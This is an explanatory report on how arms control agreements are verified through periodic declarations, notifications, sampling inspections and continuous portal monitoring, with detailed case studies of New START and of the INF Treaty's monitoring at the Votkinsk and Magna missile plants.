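# Periodic declarations and continuous monitoring for fast-changing military capabilities

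## Stocks, flows and the time between declarations

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, hold or use, and verification means checking that the parties keep to those limits. Many agreements rely on declarations. Each party lists its weapons on set dates, reports certain changes in between, and lets the other side's inspectors visit some of the listed sites. New START, the nuclear treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, called for data exchanges every six months. Such a timetable suits long-range missiles, which are large, few and slow to build. It is much less clear that it would suit software exploits (code that uses a flaw in a program to break into a computer) or advanced AI, because a state may replace or improve these between declarations.

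A bakery has most of the same features. The loaves on its shelves at any moment are its stock, and the loaves it bakes and sells per hour are flows. Its production capacity is the most its ovens and staff could bake per hour, which may be well above its normal output. Suppose the baker has promised a rival to keep no more than 200 loaves in the shop. The rival could ask for a list of what is on the shelves at eight every morning. Each list is a snapshot declaration, accurate for the moment it describes, and the first full list is the baseline for measuring later changes. The baker could also send a message whenever a tray leaves the oven, which is an event notification. Or the rival could practise continuous monitoring, with cameras always running over the oven and the shop door. With the morning lists alone, Monday and Tuesday might both show 200 loaves even though all of Monday's loaves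 had gone and been replaced.

### How quickly a list goes out of date

The basic bookkeeping is the same for loaves and for weapons:

next stock = present stock + production − losses

Losses include whatever the holder uses, scraps or finds no longer works. When production and losses balance, the stock stays level, at a size that depends on two things:

steady stock = production rate × mean lifetime

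A party that makes 100 items a year, each lasting a year on average, ends up holding 100. An inspector who knows the production rate and the mean lifetime can therefore work out the stock without seeing it, so verification might track flows instead of stocks. But any error in the assumed lifetime causes a proportional error in the estimate. If the items last two years and the inspector assumes one, the inspector will estimate a stock of 100 when the party holds 200, even if the party reported its production accurately. This is a problem for capabilities such as exploits, whose lifetimes are uncertain.

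Turnover is the share of an inventory that has been lost and replaced since the last declaration. For a declaration interval T and a mean lifetime L,

turnover = 1 − e^(−T/L)

where e is about 2.718. The formula assumes a constant loss rate, so that an old item is no likelier to disappear next week than a new one. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, derive the same expression for a search engine's copy of the web, which goes out of date as site owners change their pages between visits. They checked the assumption of random changes at a steady average rate against data from 270 websites, collected over more than four months, and found that it described real pages well.

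For a hypothetical inventory of 100 items with a mean life of one year and a declaration every six months, T/L is 0.5 and the formula gives a turnover of 39%. The count stays at 100, but about 39 of the original items have gone. Over the half-year, the party has made 50 items and lost 50. About 11 items were both made and lost between the two declarations, so they appear on neither list. If they were lost through use, they may be the items the other side most wanted to know about.

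Shorter lifetimes make the problem much worse. The last column below uses Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for the average share of a copy that is still current between refreshes, (1 − e^(−r))/r, where r = T/L.

| Mean lifetime | Original items gone after six months | Share of the list still current, on average over the six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 98% |
| 1 year | 39% | 79% |
| 3 months | 86% | 43% |
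| 1 month | over 99% | 17% |

Keeping turnover below 10% would take a declaration about every 38 days for items that last a year, and every three days for items that last a month.

These figures assume a constant loss rate. If every item lasted exactly a year and the ages were evenly spread, 50 of the original 100 would have gone after six months. If the party had built all 100 in the same week, they would all last a year and then go within a week of each other. Cho and Garcia-Molina find that visiting web pages in a fixed order keeps a copy fresher than making the same number of visits at random. For the one-year items, their formulas give 79% freshness with a fixed order and 67% with random visits. The comparison with the web is limited, however, because site owners do not time their changes to fall just after a visit. A state that means to cheat might do so, and a fixed timetable would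 make it easier.

Turnover makes a list of weapons out of date but leaves the total correct, so its effect depends on what the agreement limits. A ceiling on numbers can still work after every item has been replaced. A limit on identity, such as a rule that certain listed weapons must stay at certain bases, works only if notifications keep the list current. If the agreement limits capability, even a correct and current count may not show compliance, since a party can replace 100 items with 100 better ones.

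Adjusting a declaration for turnover cannot reveal weapons that were missing from the baseline. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, describes such a case under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union was supposed to eliminate its SS-23 missiles by November 1989. In early 1990, the United States learned of 72 SS-23s in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Moscow had never declared them and said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect.

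### Detecting a violation in time

Breakout time is the time a party needs to go from compliance to a militarily significant violation. If declarations are the only source of information, the worst case is a party that starts the day after one of them, and verification is timely only if

declaration interval + time to analyse and respond < breakout time

This is a time-based version of the standard that the American negotiator Paul Nitze set out during the Senate hearings on the INF Treaty. Hafemeister quotes him as saying that verification is effective if it reveals a significant violation early enough for a response to deny the violator the benefit. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) treats the response as a separate test of whether remedies exist that could reverse the damage in time.

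Suppose that declarations come every six months, analysis takes two months and a response takes four. Up to twelve months could then pass between the start of a violation and the end of the response. A battleship takes years to build, so the response would be complete well before the ship was. A weapon that takes three months to build would be finished first, even if the parties exchanged declarations every day, because the response alone takes four months. More frequent reporting can therefore solve only part of the problem. The remaining options are to detect preparations earlier, to have a response ready in advance, or to lengthen the breakout time.

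Limits on production capacity lengthen the time a party needs to build up its stock. Suppose a party has 100 items that last a year on average, and makes 100 a year to replace them, but its factory could make 400. At full capacity, it would pass 150 items in a little over two months and hold about 218 at the next half-yearly declaration. If the factory could make only 150 a year, the party would hold about 120 by then and would never quite reach 150, because a stock built from home production cannot settle above capacity multiplied by mean lifetime. If the other side knew the capacity, it could work out the maximum stock without counting the items, as long as the party had no second factory and could not buy items elsewhere.

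The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses a looser rule. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a passage under which detection time should roughly match the time a state would need to convert diverted material into bomb components. Taken literally, this rule leaves no time to respond. Late detection is an even greater problem when the violation can't be undone. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that if inspectors discover a prohibited AI training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they learn of the violation too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

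The definition of "militarily significant" is partly political. Hafemeister judges that none of the six INF violations in a 1993 presidential report met the standard. In one, the Soviet Union had itself notified the United States of nearly 200 journeys by missiles on their launchers, a practice the treaty allowed only at repair or elimination sites. By then, Secretary of State James Baker had added another aim for verification, detecting patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. Daley cites the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, in which Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt that government would accept.

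### What inspection gives away

More observation gives more warning, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the obstacle to observing everything is what else inspectors would learn. In their model, one state can arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating (the transparency requirement) without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal (the security requirement). More openness makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder. When unilateral intelligence is too weak, a deal is possible only if some level of openness satisfies both.

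In simplified form, leaving out the discounting of future gains, cheating does not pay when

[s + d(1 − s)] × V ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that a period of secret arming succeeds, d is the chance that the monitor detects the attempt, V is the value the two sides save by keeping the deal, G is what the cheat gains from success compared with punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The bracket is the chance that the cheat loses the benefits of the deal, either because the new weapons become known once they exist or the monitor catches the effort first. With invented values of 10 for V, 30 for G and 1 for k, a detection chance of 11% is enough to deter arming that has a 10% chance of success in each period. If the chance of success is 30%, the detection chance must be 71%.

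Faster arming therefore calls for closer monitoring, which exposes more of the inspected side's secrets. Coe and Vaynman add that inspections must also be more intrusive for capabilities that are small, can be made at many sites, or resemble civilian goods, and they contrast warships with cyber weapons on these points. The model may be too optimistic about exploits because it assumes that the other side learns at once when arming succeeds, but the holder of an exploit has good reason to keep it secret, since the software's maker could fix the flaw.

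The historical evidence is strongest for Iraq in the 1990s. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not examine one activity without learning about the other. Captured recordings show senior Iraqi officials discussing that danger, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact coup plotters. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The great powers did limit large warships, whose construction spies could watch without inspectors.

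Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This share does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, and they chose the cases for variety, so it remains hard to say how often the trade-off is decisive.

States can also ease the trade-off. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then found it could not accept them on its own soil. The parties settled on narrower inspections that revealed less. A neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying could in principle remove the trade-off, but each side would have to trust that the other had not infiltrated the monitor.

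In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) propose two properties of a technology that affect how severe the trade-off is. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on the technology's physical features, on how states develop and deploy it, and on how fast they could convert civilian versions to military use, which directly affects breakout time. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. Inspectors must look harder when distinguishability is low, and in doing so they see more unrelated secrets if integration is also high. Vaynman and Volpe apply both properties to 24 kinds of armament.

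| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with a wide choice of monitoring | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: treaties that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, space systems since 1970: almost no treaties |

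They call the bottom right-hand corner a dead zone. Its one agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

How much of this is due to the technology itself is debatable. American and Soviet negotiators failed to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but succeeded in limiting them in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which are among the tools a state uses on its own to check on another, known to diplomats as national technical means. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American satellites could already see the main Soviet launch facilities in 1962. But space rockets and missiles were hard to tell apart because they used the same boosters and pads, and this became easier when missiles moved into silos. Better satellites and the move to silos probably both helped. Domestic politics also matters. In a later book, Vaynman argues that leadership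 changes and social unrest can open the way to agreements and affect how closely the parties monitor them.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because any sign of military use would lie deep inside the software. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, but admit that states could then respond only after the harm was done. Daley is somewhat more hopeful about the computers that train AI models, since a large cluster of chips is a physical installation with visible power and cooling, although it may serve commercial and military users at once. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Vaynman and Volpe left the means of production and components such as microprocessors out of their data. Their results do not show whether states could verify chips, factories or rates of production when they cannot verify the finished capability.

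That has to be worked out case by case, with the same five questions each time:

1. What does each party declare: a number, a list of particular items, a rate of production or a level of capability?
2. How often does it declare, and how soon must it report a change?
3. What can the other side see between declarations?
4. How long would a militarily significant violation take, compared with the time needed to notice it and respond?
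5. Which secrets does the inspected party give away?

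## New START: a half-yearly database kept current by notifications

New START limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia from 5 February 2011 until February 2026. Twice a year, the two sides exchanged full lists to check a database that both governments kept up to date with thousands of notifications, usually sent within days of a change. The main information these notifications did not keep current was the number of warheads on missiles, and this gap mattered a great deal once the verification system began to break down.

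### What the parties counted

After a seven-year reduction period, each party could have no more than:

- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not

The missiles were intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). A missile counted as deployed while it was in or on its launcher, which could be a silo, a mobile launch vehicle or a submarine's launch tube. If a crew removed the missile, even for maintenance, both the missile and the launcher became non-deployed.

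The US government explained these rules to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. The ceiling of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers was meant to prevent breakout. A party with 700 deployed systems could have only 100 more in reserve, so it could not keep hundreds of empty silos ready for a sudden expansion. The treaty did not limit the number of missiles in storage, but the parties had to declare them.

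New START did not limit warheads in storage either. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021) estimates that the United States had about 3,800 warheads in its stockpile and Russia about 4,497. The United States counted 1,357 warheads as deployed, and Russia counted 1,456. Both countries also had missiles that could carry more warheads than they normally did. A party could therefore exceed the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads without building anything, by loading stored warheads onto missiles it already had.

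The counting rule made such a change harder to follow. Under the first START treaty, signed in 1991, every deployed missile of a given type counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads, even if it carried fewer. New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile. (A reentry vehicle protects a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere.) This made the total more accurate, but it could now change without any missile moving. Bombers continued to have a fixed value, set at one warhead each. Neither country routinely kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an actual count would have been zero.

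### Five days for missiles, six months for warheads

Each party had 45 days from the treaty's entry into force to provide a baseline declaration, with figures accurate for the day the treaty took effect. It listed missiles, launchers and bombers by base, along with warhead totals and technical data. Full updates followed every six months, with figures as of 1 March and 1 September, and were due within 30 days of those dates.

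Between the half-yearly exchanges, a party had five days to report almost any event that changed the database. Its message had to contain enough detail for the other side to make the same change in its own copy. Each side sent and received these messages through its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a government office.

| Event | When the other side had to hear of it |
|---|---|
| A missile enters or leaves its launcher | Within 5 days |
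| A stored missile moves to another site | Within 5 days |
| A party plans to destroy or convert a weapon | At least 30 days before work starts, then within 5 days of the start and of the finish |
| A crew adds warheads to a deployed missile or removes some | In the next half-yearly update |

The last row is the exception. If a party loaded 20 extra warheads onto missiles in their silos on 2 March, it would first have to include them in its figures for 1 September, which the other side might not receive until the end of that month, nearly seven months after the loading. If the party removed them in August, they would never appear in the figures. The limit of 1,550 applied every day, but a party had to state its total for only two days a year. The declaration interval in the timeliness condition set out earlier was therefore about five days for missiles and up to seven months for warheads.

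The number of deployed warheads also changed considerably for routine reasons. Between September 2020 and March 2021, the American total fell by 100, or about 7%, and the number of deployed missiles and bombers fell by 24. FAS attributed these declines to launchers going in and out of maintenance rather than to real cuts. These are net changes, so the actual movements in each direction may have been larger.

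### One missile's paper trail

Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a sequence of letters or numbers that its owner could not change after reporting it. The other side received a new solid-fuelled missile's identifier at least 48 hours before the missile left the factory. Suppose that some years later such a missile is in a silo with three warheads on it, and its owner decides to put it in storage.

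1. A crew lifts the missile out of the silo. Within five days, the owner reports the identifier, the place, the date and the change of status. The other side subtracts one from the count of deployed missiles. The count of launchers stays the same, because the silo still exists and is now listed as empty.
2. A transporter takes the missile to a storage site. The journey may last no more than 30 days and must end at a site in the database. The owner's message has two parts, one subtracting the missile from the base and the other adding it to the storage site. The two entries have to balance, so a missile cannot leave one list without joining another.
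3. Inspectors may later visit the storage site and read the identifier. If the missile is inside a canister, the owner must repeat the number on the outside. A missile with the wrong number would mean that either the message or the database was false.
4. If the owner eventually destroys the missile, it gives notice before and after, and generally leaves the remains in the open for up to 60 days so that satellites can see them. Firing the missile in a test also removes it from the count, and the owner must report that too.

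The owner never sends a notification about the three warheads themselves. The other side can work out that they are no longer deployed, because the missile that carried them is in storage. But if the crew then puts three extra warheads on a missile in the next silo, that missile's status and location stay the same, so the owner has nothing to report until the next half-yearly update.

The database listed where each weapon was based, so the parties could count each other's forces, but it did not give every weapon's live position. Mobile ICBMs could leave their bases and drive anywhere in the country, and submarines went to sea without reporting where they were. This was deliberate, because both governments thought that missiles an enemy could not find made a first strike less attractive.

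By March 2021, the two sides had exchanged 21,727 notifications, or about six a day. The exchanges continued for two more years. At the latest pace FAS reported, nearly 860 in six months, the total would have reached roughly 25,000 by the time Russia stopped sending notifications.

### Counting warheads one missile at a time

Each party could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections at operating bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, and only these could check how many warheads a deployed missile carried. Up to eight were Type Two inspections, which covered stored and destroyed weapons, and sites that had once held them.

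The procedure left the host little time to hide anything. The inspecting side announced its arrival at least 32 hours ahead but named the base only after its team had landed, normally within four hours. The host then had one hour to freeze activity there. It could not take missiles away, open silo doors or start work on reentry vehicles. When the team reached the base, an escort gave its leader a written list showing how many reentry vehicles were on each deployed missile. The team chose one missile to check only after receiving this list.

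The rules also covered the possibility that a host would keep overloaded missiles away from base. If fewer than half of an ICBM base's deployed missiles were present, or fewer than 30% of a submarine base's, the inspection team could choose another site or go home without using up one of its ten inspections.

The host could remove the missile's front section and prepare it in a closed room, out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors could search the room for spare reentry vehicles beforehand, watch or seal the exits during the preparation, and search again afterwards. The host could cover each reentry vehicle, provided the covers did not hide how many there were. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look, from no more than five metres away. If the host declared that an object on the front section was not nuclear, it had to demonstrate this, and could choose to do so with a neutron detector.

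These rules were a compromise on the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The inspectors learned the number of reentry vehicles but not their exact shape, and they took no photographs themselves. Shipyards were closed to them because the parties saw no adequate way to protect sensitive equipment there. A submarine under repair stayed on its home base's list, and the other side relied on satellites to follow it.

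Ten missiles a year is a small sample of several hundred. It could still deter false declarations because the host had to commit itself to a figure for every missile before it knew which one the team would choose. If a fraction f of the missiles carry more warheads than the host declares, and every missile is equally likely to be chosen, the chance that ten inspections find at least one false figure is

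1 − (1 − f)^10

If a party with a hypothetical force of 500 missiles hides 100 warheads by putting one extra on each of 100 missiles, f is 20% and the chance of detection within a year is 89%. If it puts two extra on each of 50 missiles, the chance falls to 65%, and with five extra on each of 20 missiles it falls to 34%. A party that hides only ten warheads, on ten separate missiles, has an 18% chance of being caught. The real chances would have been lower, since some of the ten visits went to bomber bases and some submarines were always at sea, where inspectors couldn't reach them. Sampling therefore strongly deterred widespread false declarations but did little to deter a few.

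However, inspectors could not measure the national total directly. If a base held more warheads than the host had declared in the last half-yearly update, the host could truthfully explain that it had loaded the extra ones since, which the treaty allowed. To prove that a party was over 1,550 between updates, the other side would have had to count the warheads at every base at the same time. An inspection tested whether the host's list for one base was accurate, which made the half-yearly totals more believable.

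The two countries carried out 328 inspections in all. Each was allowed 18 a year, or 324 between them over the first nine years, so they used almost all of them.

### New types and test flights

All three limits applied to numbers, and a new missile counted the same as the one it replaced, so the parties were free to modernise. A party developing a new type of missile had to report when the first prototype arrived at a declared site, and declare the new type after the twentieth flight test, or 30 days before deployment if that came sooner. It then put an example on display so that the other side's inspectors would know its dimensions. Twenty test flights normally take years, so the other side had plenty of time to learn about a new missile.

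Weapons that did not fit the treaty's definitions were harder to deal with. If one side thought a "new kind" of strategic weapon was emerging, it could raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed problems with the treaty. The United States held that future non-nuclear systems outside the definitions would not count. If Russia disagreed, Washington would have to try to settle the question in the commission but could deploy the weapon in the meantime.

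The parties also exchanged telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. Each year they agreed to share recordings from an equal number of launches, up to five each. Unlike a count of missiles, telemetry reveals something about how a missile performs. But no ceiling in New START depended on performance, and the parties described the exchange as a way to build openness. The treaty therefore offers little experience of verifying a limit on quality.

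### Losing one layer at a time

The verification system stopped working in stages, which gives a rough test of what each part had contributed. Inspections stopped first, when the two sides suspended them in 2020 because of the coronavirus. None took place after 1 April of that year. In 2021, FAS judged that notifications and national technical means still provided adequate verification, although it hoped that inspections would soon resume. They never did, and from 2022 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty by refusing to admit American inspectors.

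On 28 February 2023, Russia told the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped providing half-yearly updates and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. In response, it withheld its own update for 1 March and stopped sending notifications on 1 June. The commission stopped meeting, and the two countries stopped exchanging telemetry. Russia continued to say that it would respect the three numerical limits.

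This left each side to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* covering 2024, the State Department could not certify that Russia was complying. It had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits that year. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year, and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of that time.

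The difference between the two findings follows from what an outside observer can see. A large build-up would probably have involved new launchers, or unusual activity at many bases at once. A few extra warheads under the nose cones of existing missiles would leave much less to see from above. According to the State Department's report, the treaty had provided information that national technical means could not provide on their own, and each part of the system had supplied something different:

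- The half-yearly updates gave warhead totals for the whole force and for each base, which served as a baseline.
- The notifications showed when missiles went in or out of service, which helped analysts to estimate both large and small changes in the number of warheads.
- The inspections gave figures for individual missiles, a direct check on up to ten of them a year, and a reason not to lie.

Although the notifications left out warheads, losing them may have mattered more than it seems. A submarine that comes back from long maintenance can return dozens of warheads to the count at once. If Russia was just below the limit of 1,550, ordinary maintenance might have taken it over for a few weeks without any intent to cheat. With notifications, American analysts could have followed such changes as they happened. By the end of 2024, the last Russian notification was 22 months old, and the last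 full list described Russian forces as of 1 September 2022.

National technical means include intercepted signals and other intelligence as well as satellite pictures, so the 2024 finding does not show what satellites can do alone. The State Department also put further details in a classified annex. Its analysts could also draw on twelve years of declarations and nine years of inspections, so they knew where the bases were and how many warheads Russia had recently declared at each one. A country with satellite pictures but no such history would probably have been much less certain.

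Part of the doubt came from how close Russia was to the ceiling. If its last declared total had been 300 below the limit, the same intelligence might have been enough for the State Department to certify compliance. The State Department acknowledged that even the full system of inspections, updates and notifications would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number of deployed warheads in 2024. Some uncertainty is to be expected when the parties state their warhead totals only twice a year.

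The United States could tolerate this uncertainty partly because both nuclear arsenals were so large. The State Department called the possible excess a serious compliance concern, but it did not find that Russia's violations threatened American national security. With about 1,500 warheads on each side, a few more for a few months would hardly have changed the military balance. A six-month reporting gap would be far more dangerous if a handful of undeclared weapons could decide a conflict.

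### Expiry and the state of talks

New START had a ten-year term and could be extended once, by up to five years. The two countries agreed to the full extension in 2021, so the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting its central limits while the two sides negotiated a replacement. President Donald Trump turned this down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Even if Trump had accepted, each country would still have had to rely on its own intelligence unless they also resumed exchanging data.

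Two days after New START expired, the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked, but no treaty resulted.

Trump wants a "modernized" agreement that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there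 were no grounds yet for early disarmament talks among the three countries, according to *Рябков* (2026) by the Russian state broadcaster RT. In December, the Arms Control Association found that the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China.

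## Votkinsk and Magna: counting missiles at the factory gate

New START tracked missiles the two countries already had. The INF Treaty also needed a check on new ones, because it banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side had three years to destroy its own, and after that even one new missile would be a violation. The United States therefore kept inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, day and night, from July 1988 until May 2001. Moscow did the same at a factory in Magna, Utah.

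### Two missiles in similar canisters

The Soviet factory was the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. It had assembled the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile that the treaty banned, and it continued to assemble the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. According to Joseph Harahan's official history for the On-Site Inspection Agency (2019), the American body that carried out the inspections, the two missiles had similar first stages, came in canisters of about the same size and weight, and left the plant on similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but the canister hid this difference. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

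A satellite picture of the railcar would have been little help in telling an SS-20 from an SS-25. In *The INF Treaty*, the agency's director, Roland Lajoie, explains that Washington wanted to be sure no SS-20s were leaving among the SS-25s to form a secret force. The gate was a good place to look because Votkinsk was a final assembly plant. Rocket motors, canisters and other parts came from various factories, but all the finished missiles left from Votkinsk.

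The United States was not building any permitted missile that resembled a banned one, but the Soviet Union wanted equal rights, so the treaty let it monitor a former production plant instead, Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, near Salt Lake City. The plant had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect. Since production had already stopped, monitoring Magna was probably more important for equal treatment than for catching violations.

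### From the fence to the canister

Each side could have up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant. They could watch the exits and patrol the perimeter but not go inside. The perimeter at Votkinsk was 4.7 kilometres long. At Magna, Hercules built a double fence nine feet high and two miles long to separate the former Pershing area from the rest of a large rocket-motor complex. Any vehicle big enough to carry a Pershing II's first stage had to leave by a single new road, which ran past the Soviet inspection post. Smaller vehicles could use two other exits, which the inspectors also watched.

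Size was the main test for deciding which vehicles to inspect at the Magna plant. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week, and hardly any could have held a missile. The Americans had to declare any vehicle large enough to contain a stage as big as the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. Soviet inspectors then checked the cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod. In December 1989, the two governments lowered the length criterion to 3.25 metres.

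Votkinsk needed a more elaborate procedure, because missiles really were coming out:

1. Soviet officials declared that a railcar with a missile was about to leave. Sensors in the ground set off an alarm in the American control room whenever any vehicle left, so an undeclared one would not have gone unnoticed. An infrared device recorded the vehicle's outline and compared it with SS-20 data.
2. The inspectors stopped the railcar and measured it. They then went inside and measured the canister.
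3. Up to eight times a year, the inspectors could pick a missile at random and have its canister opened. The railcar went into a special building, where the front dome came off and the inspectors looked in.
4. From 1990, every railcar carrying a missile also passed through an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage.

The X-ray mattered because eight canisters were a small sample. Suppose 80 missiles left the plant in a year and the inspectors opened eight canisters at random. If one of the 80 was an SS-20, they would have a 10% chance of finding it. If five were, the chance of finding at least one would be 42%, and if 20 were, it would be 91%. Lajoie notes that even with a canister open, inspectors had difficulty seeing past the third stage, so the United States was also negotiating for an instrument that could reach in and measure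 the second. CargoScan could check the second stage on every missile.

CargoScan was built to detect an SS-20 hidden in a sleeve made to look like an SS-25, but Lajoie admitted that this was not the most likely way to cheat. A government planning to break the treaty would be unlikely to choose the one place in the Soviet Union where 30 Americans were permanently stationed. Gate monitoring probably helped mainly by making the existing assembly line useless for cheating. The Soviet Union would have needed a second line elsewhere, which would have taken time to build and which American intelligence could have found.

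### The X-ray dispute of 1990

For more than a year and a half, the inspectors worked without CargoScan. Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty cited the delay as evidence that such agreements could not be verified, according to The Moscow Times (2015). American technicians installed the X-ray equipment in January 1990 and declared it ready.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' online copy of Harahan's history, Soviet officials raised objections in late February about the storage of the magnetic tapes, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused because it had not yet accepted that the scanning system was operational. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building inside the American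 compound, under constant watch, while their governments discussed the matter.

On the evening of 9 March, plant officials said that they were taking the missile away and that more would follow without scans. Peterson protested that this violated American rights under the treaty, and asked for photographs and for the canister to be opened. The Soviet side opened it. Two more missiles left the same day after manual checks but no X-ray. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant working out new procedures. CargoScan was running by the end of March.

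The Soviet worry was reasonable. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) explains that Moscow feared the X-rays would reveal secrets of the SS-25, which the treaty did not limit. The designers had tried to prevent this by building a machine that could distinguish the two missiles without recording details of the SS-25's rocket motors. The compromise of March 1990 changed how the two sides operated the machine but did not reduce what it could verify.

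Three unscanned missiles could not have altered the military balance, and the older checks still worked during the dispute. But if Washington had dropped its objection, the plant's managers could have decided which missiles the inspectors scanned. Continuous monitoring depends on the host's cooperation every day, so the host has more chances to obstruct it than it has with occasional inspections.

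### The price of watching a gate

The treaty gave both sides the same rights, including 30 inspectors at the other's plant, but the United States spent more as host at Magna than on setting up its own post at Votkinsk, in the Urals. The Congressional Budget Office put the American cost of setting up the Votkinsk post at $45–50 million. Setting up Magna cost the United States $105–110 million. Most of the difference seems to come from about $100 million that the government reportedly spent on making communications around Magna more secure, so that Soviet inspectors could not pick up information unrelated to the treaty.

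| Cost to the United States, in 1990 dollars | Votkinsk (as inspector) | Magna (as host) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the site | $45–50 million | $105–110 million |
| Running it, per year | $10–20 million | $20–30 million |

CargoScan alone cost about $40 million, including research and development. Trembley's *Logistics Support for U.S. Perimeter and Portal Monitoring Sites* (1990) reports an estimate of $12.4 million for the Votkinsk monitoring system, excluding research and development, plus more than $10 million to install, supply and run it until July 1989. None of these figures is exact. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found that agencies did not always record treaty costs separately and left out the salaries of full-time military staff.

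A private contractor, Hughes Technical Services, supplied up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk, including engineers, linguists and cooks, under a $1.8 million contract. A few officers supervised them and dealt with the Soviet side. A nurse who worked there in the early 1990s recalled 12-hour shifts in a small metal building full of equipment. The staff lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask a day ahead to leave, often without success, and always went out with escorts.

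These restrictions limited what the Americans could learn about the surrounding area, but could not hide the flow of permitted missiles. By checking every missile that left Votkinsk, the Americans also learned how many SS-25s the plant was shipping and when, although the INF Treaty did not limit SS-25s.

### START I turns the gate into a counter

That information became useful in its own right under START I, which took effect in December 1994. The treaty allowed mobile intercontinental missiles but limited them, so inspectors at the gate now had to count permitted missiles as well as look for banned ones. Satellites could count silos, but a missile on a truck or train might be almost anywhere, and the gate was one of the few places every new mobile missile had to pass.

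The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency took over the American monitoring. The agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* describes operations that began in January 1995 at Votkinsk and at the plant in Pavlograd, Ukraine, that had assembled the SS-24. Monitoring at Pavlograd ended after less than five months. Russia's right to monitor the plant at Promontory, Utah, that assembled the American Peacekeeper missile lapsed in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that production had ended. INF monitoring stopped at Votkinsk and Magna the following month. American monitors remained at Votkinsk under START, but Russia no longer had monitors at any American plant.

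Under START I, monitors measured and looked at each canister but could not use X-rays. They also recorded a unique identifier on every SS-25 and its successor, the SS-27. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol* required the host's escort to satisfy the monitors that any vehicle not declared as carrying a missile had none inside.

Counting missiles at the factory gate can replace searching for them. Suppose the two sides agree on a baseline of 300 mobile missiles. If monitors then see 40 new ones leave the only factory, and the owner destroys or test-fires 25 in view of the other side, 315 remain, wherever they are. This works better than estimating the stock from the production rate and an assumed lifetime, because the other side sees both the production and the losses.

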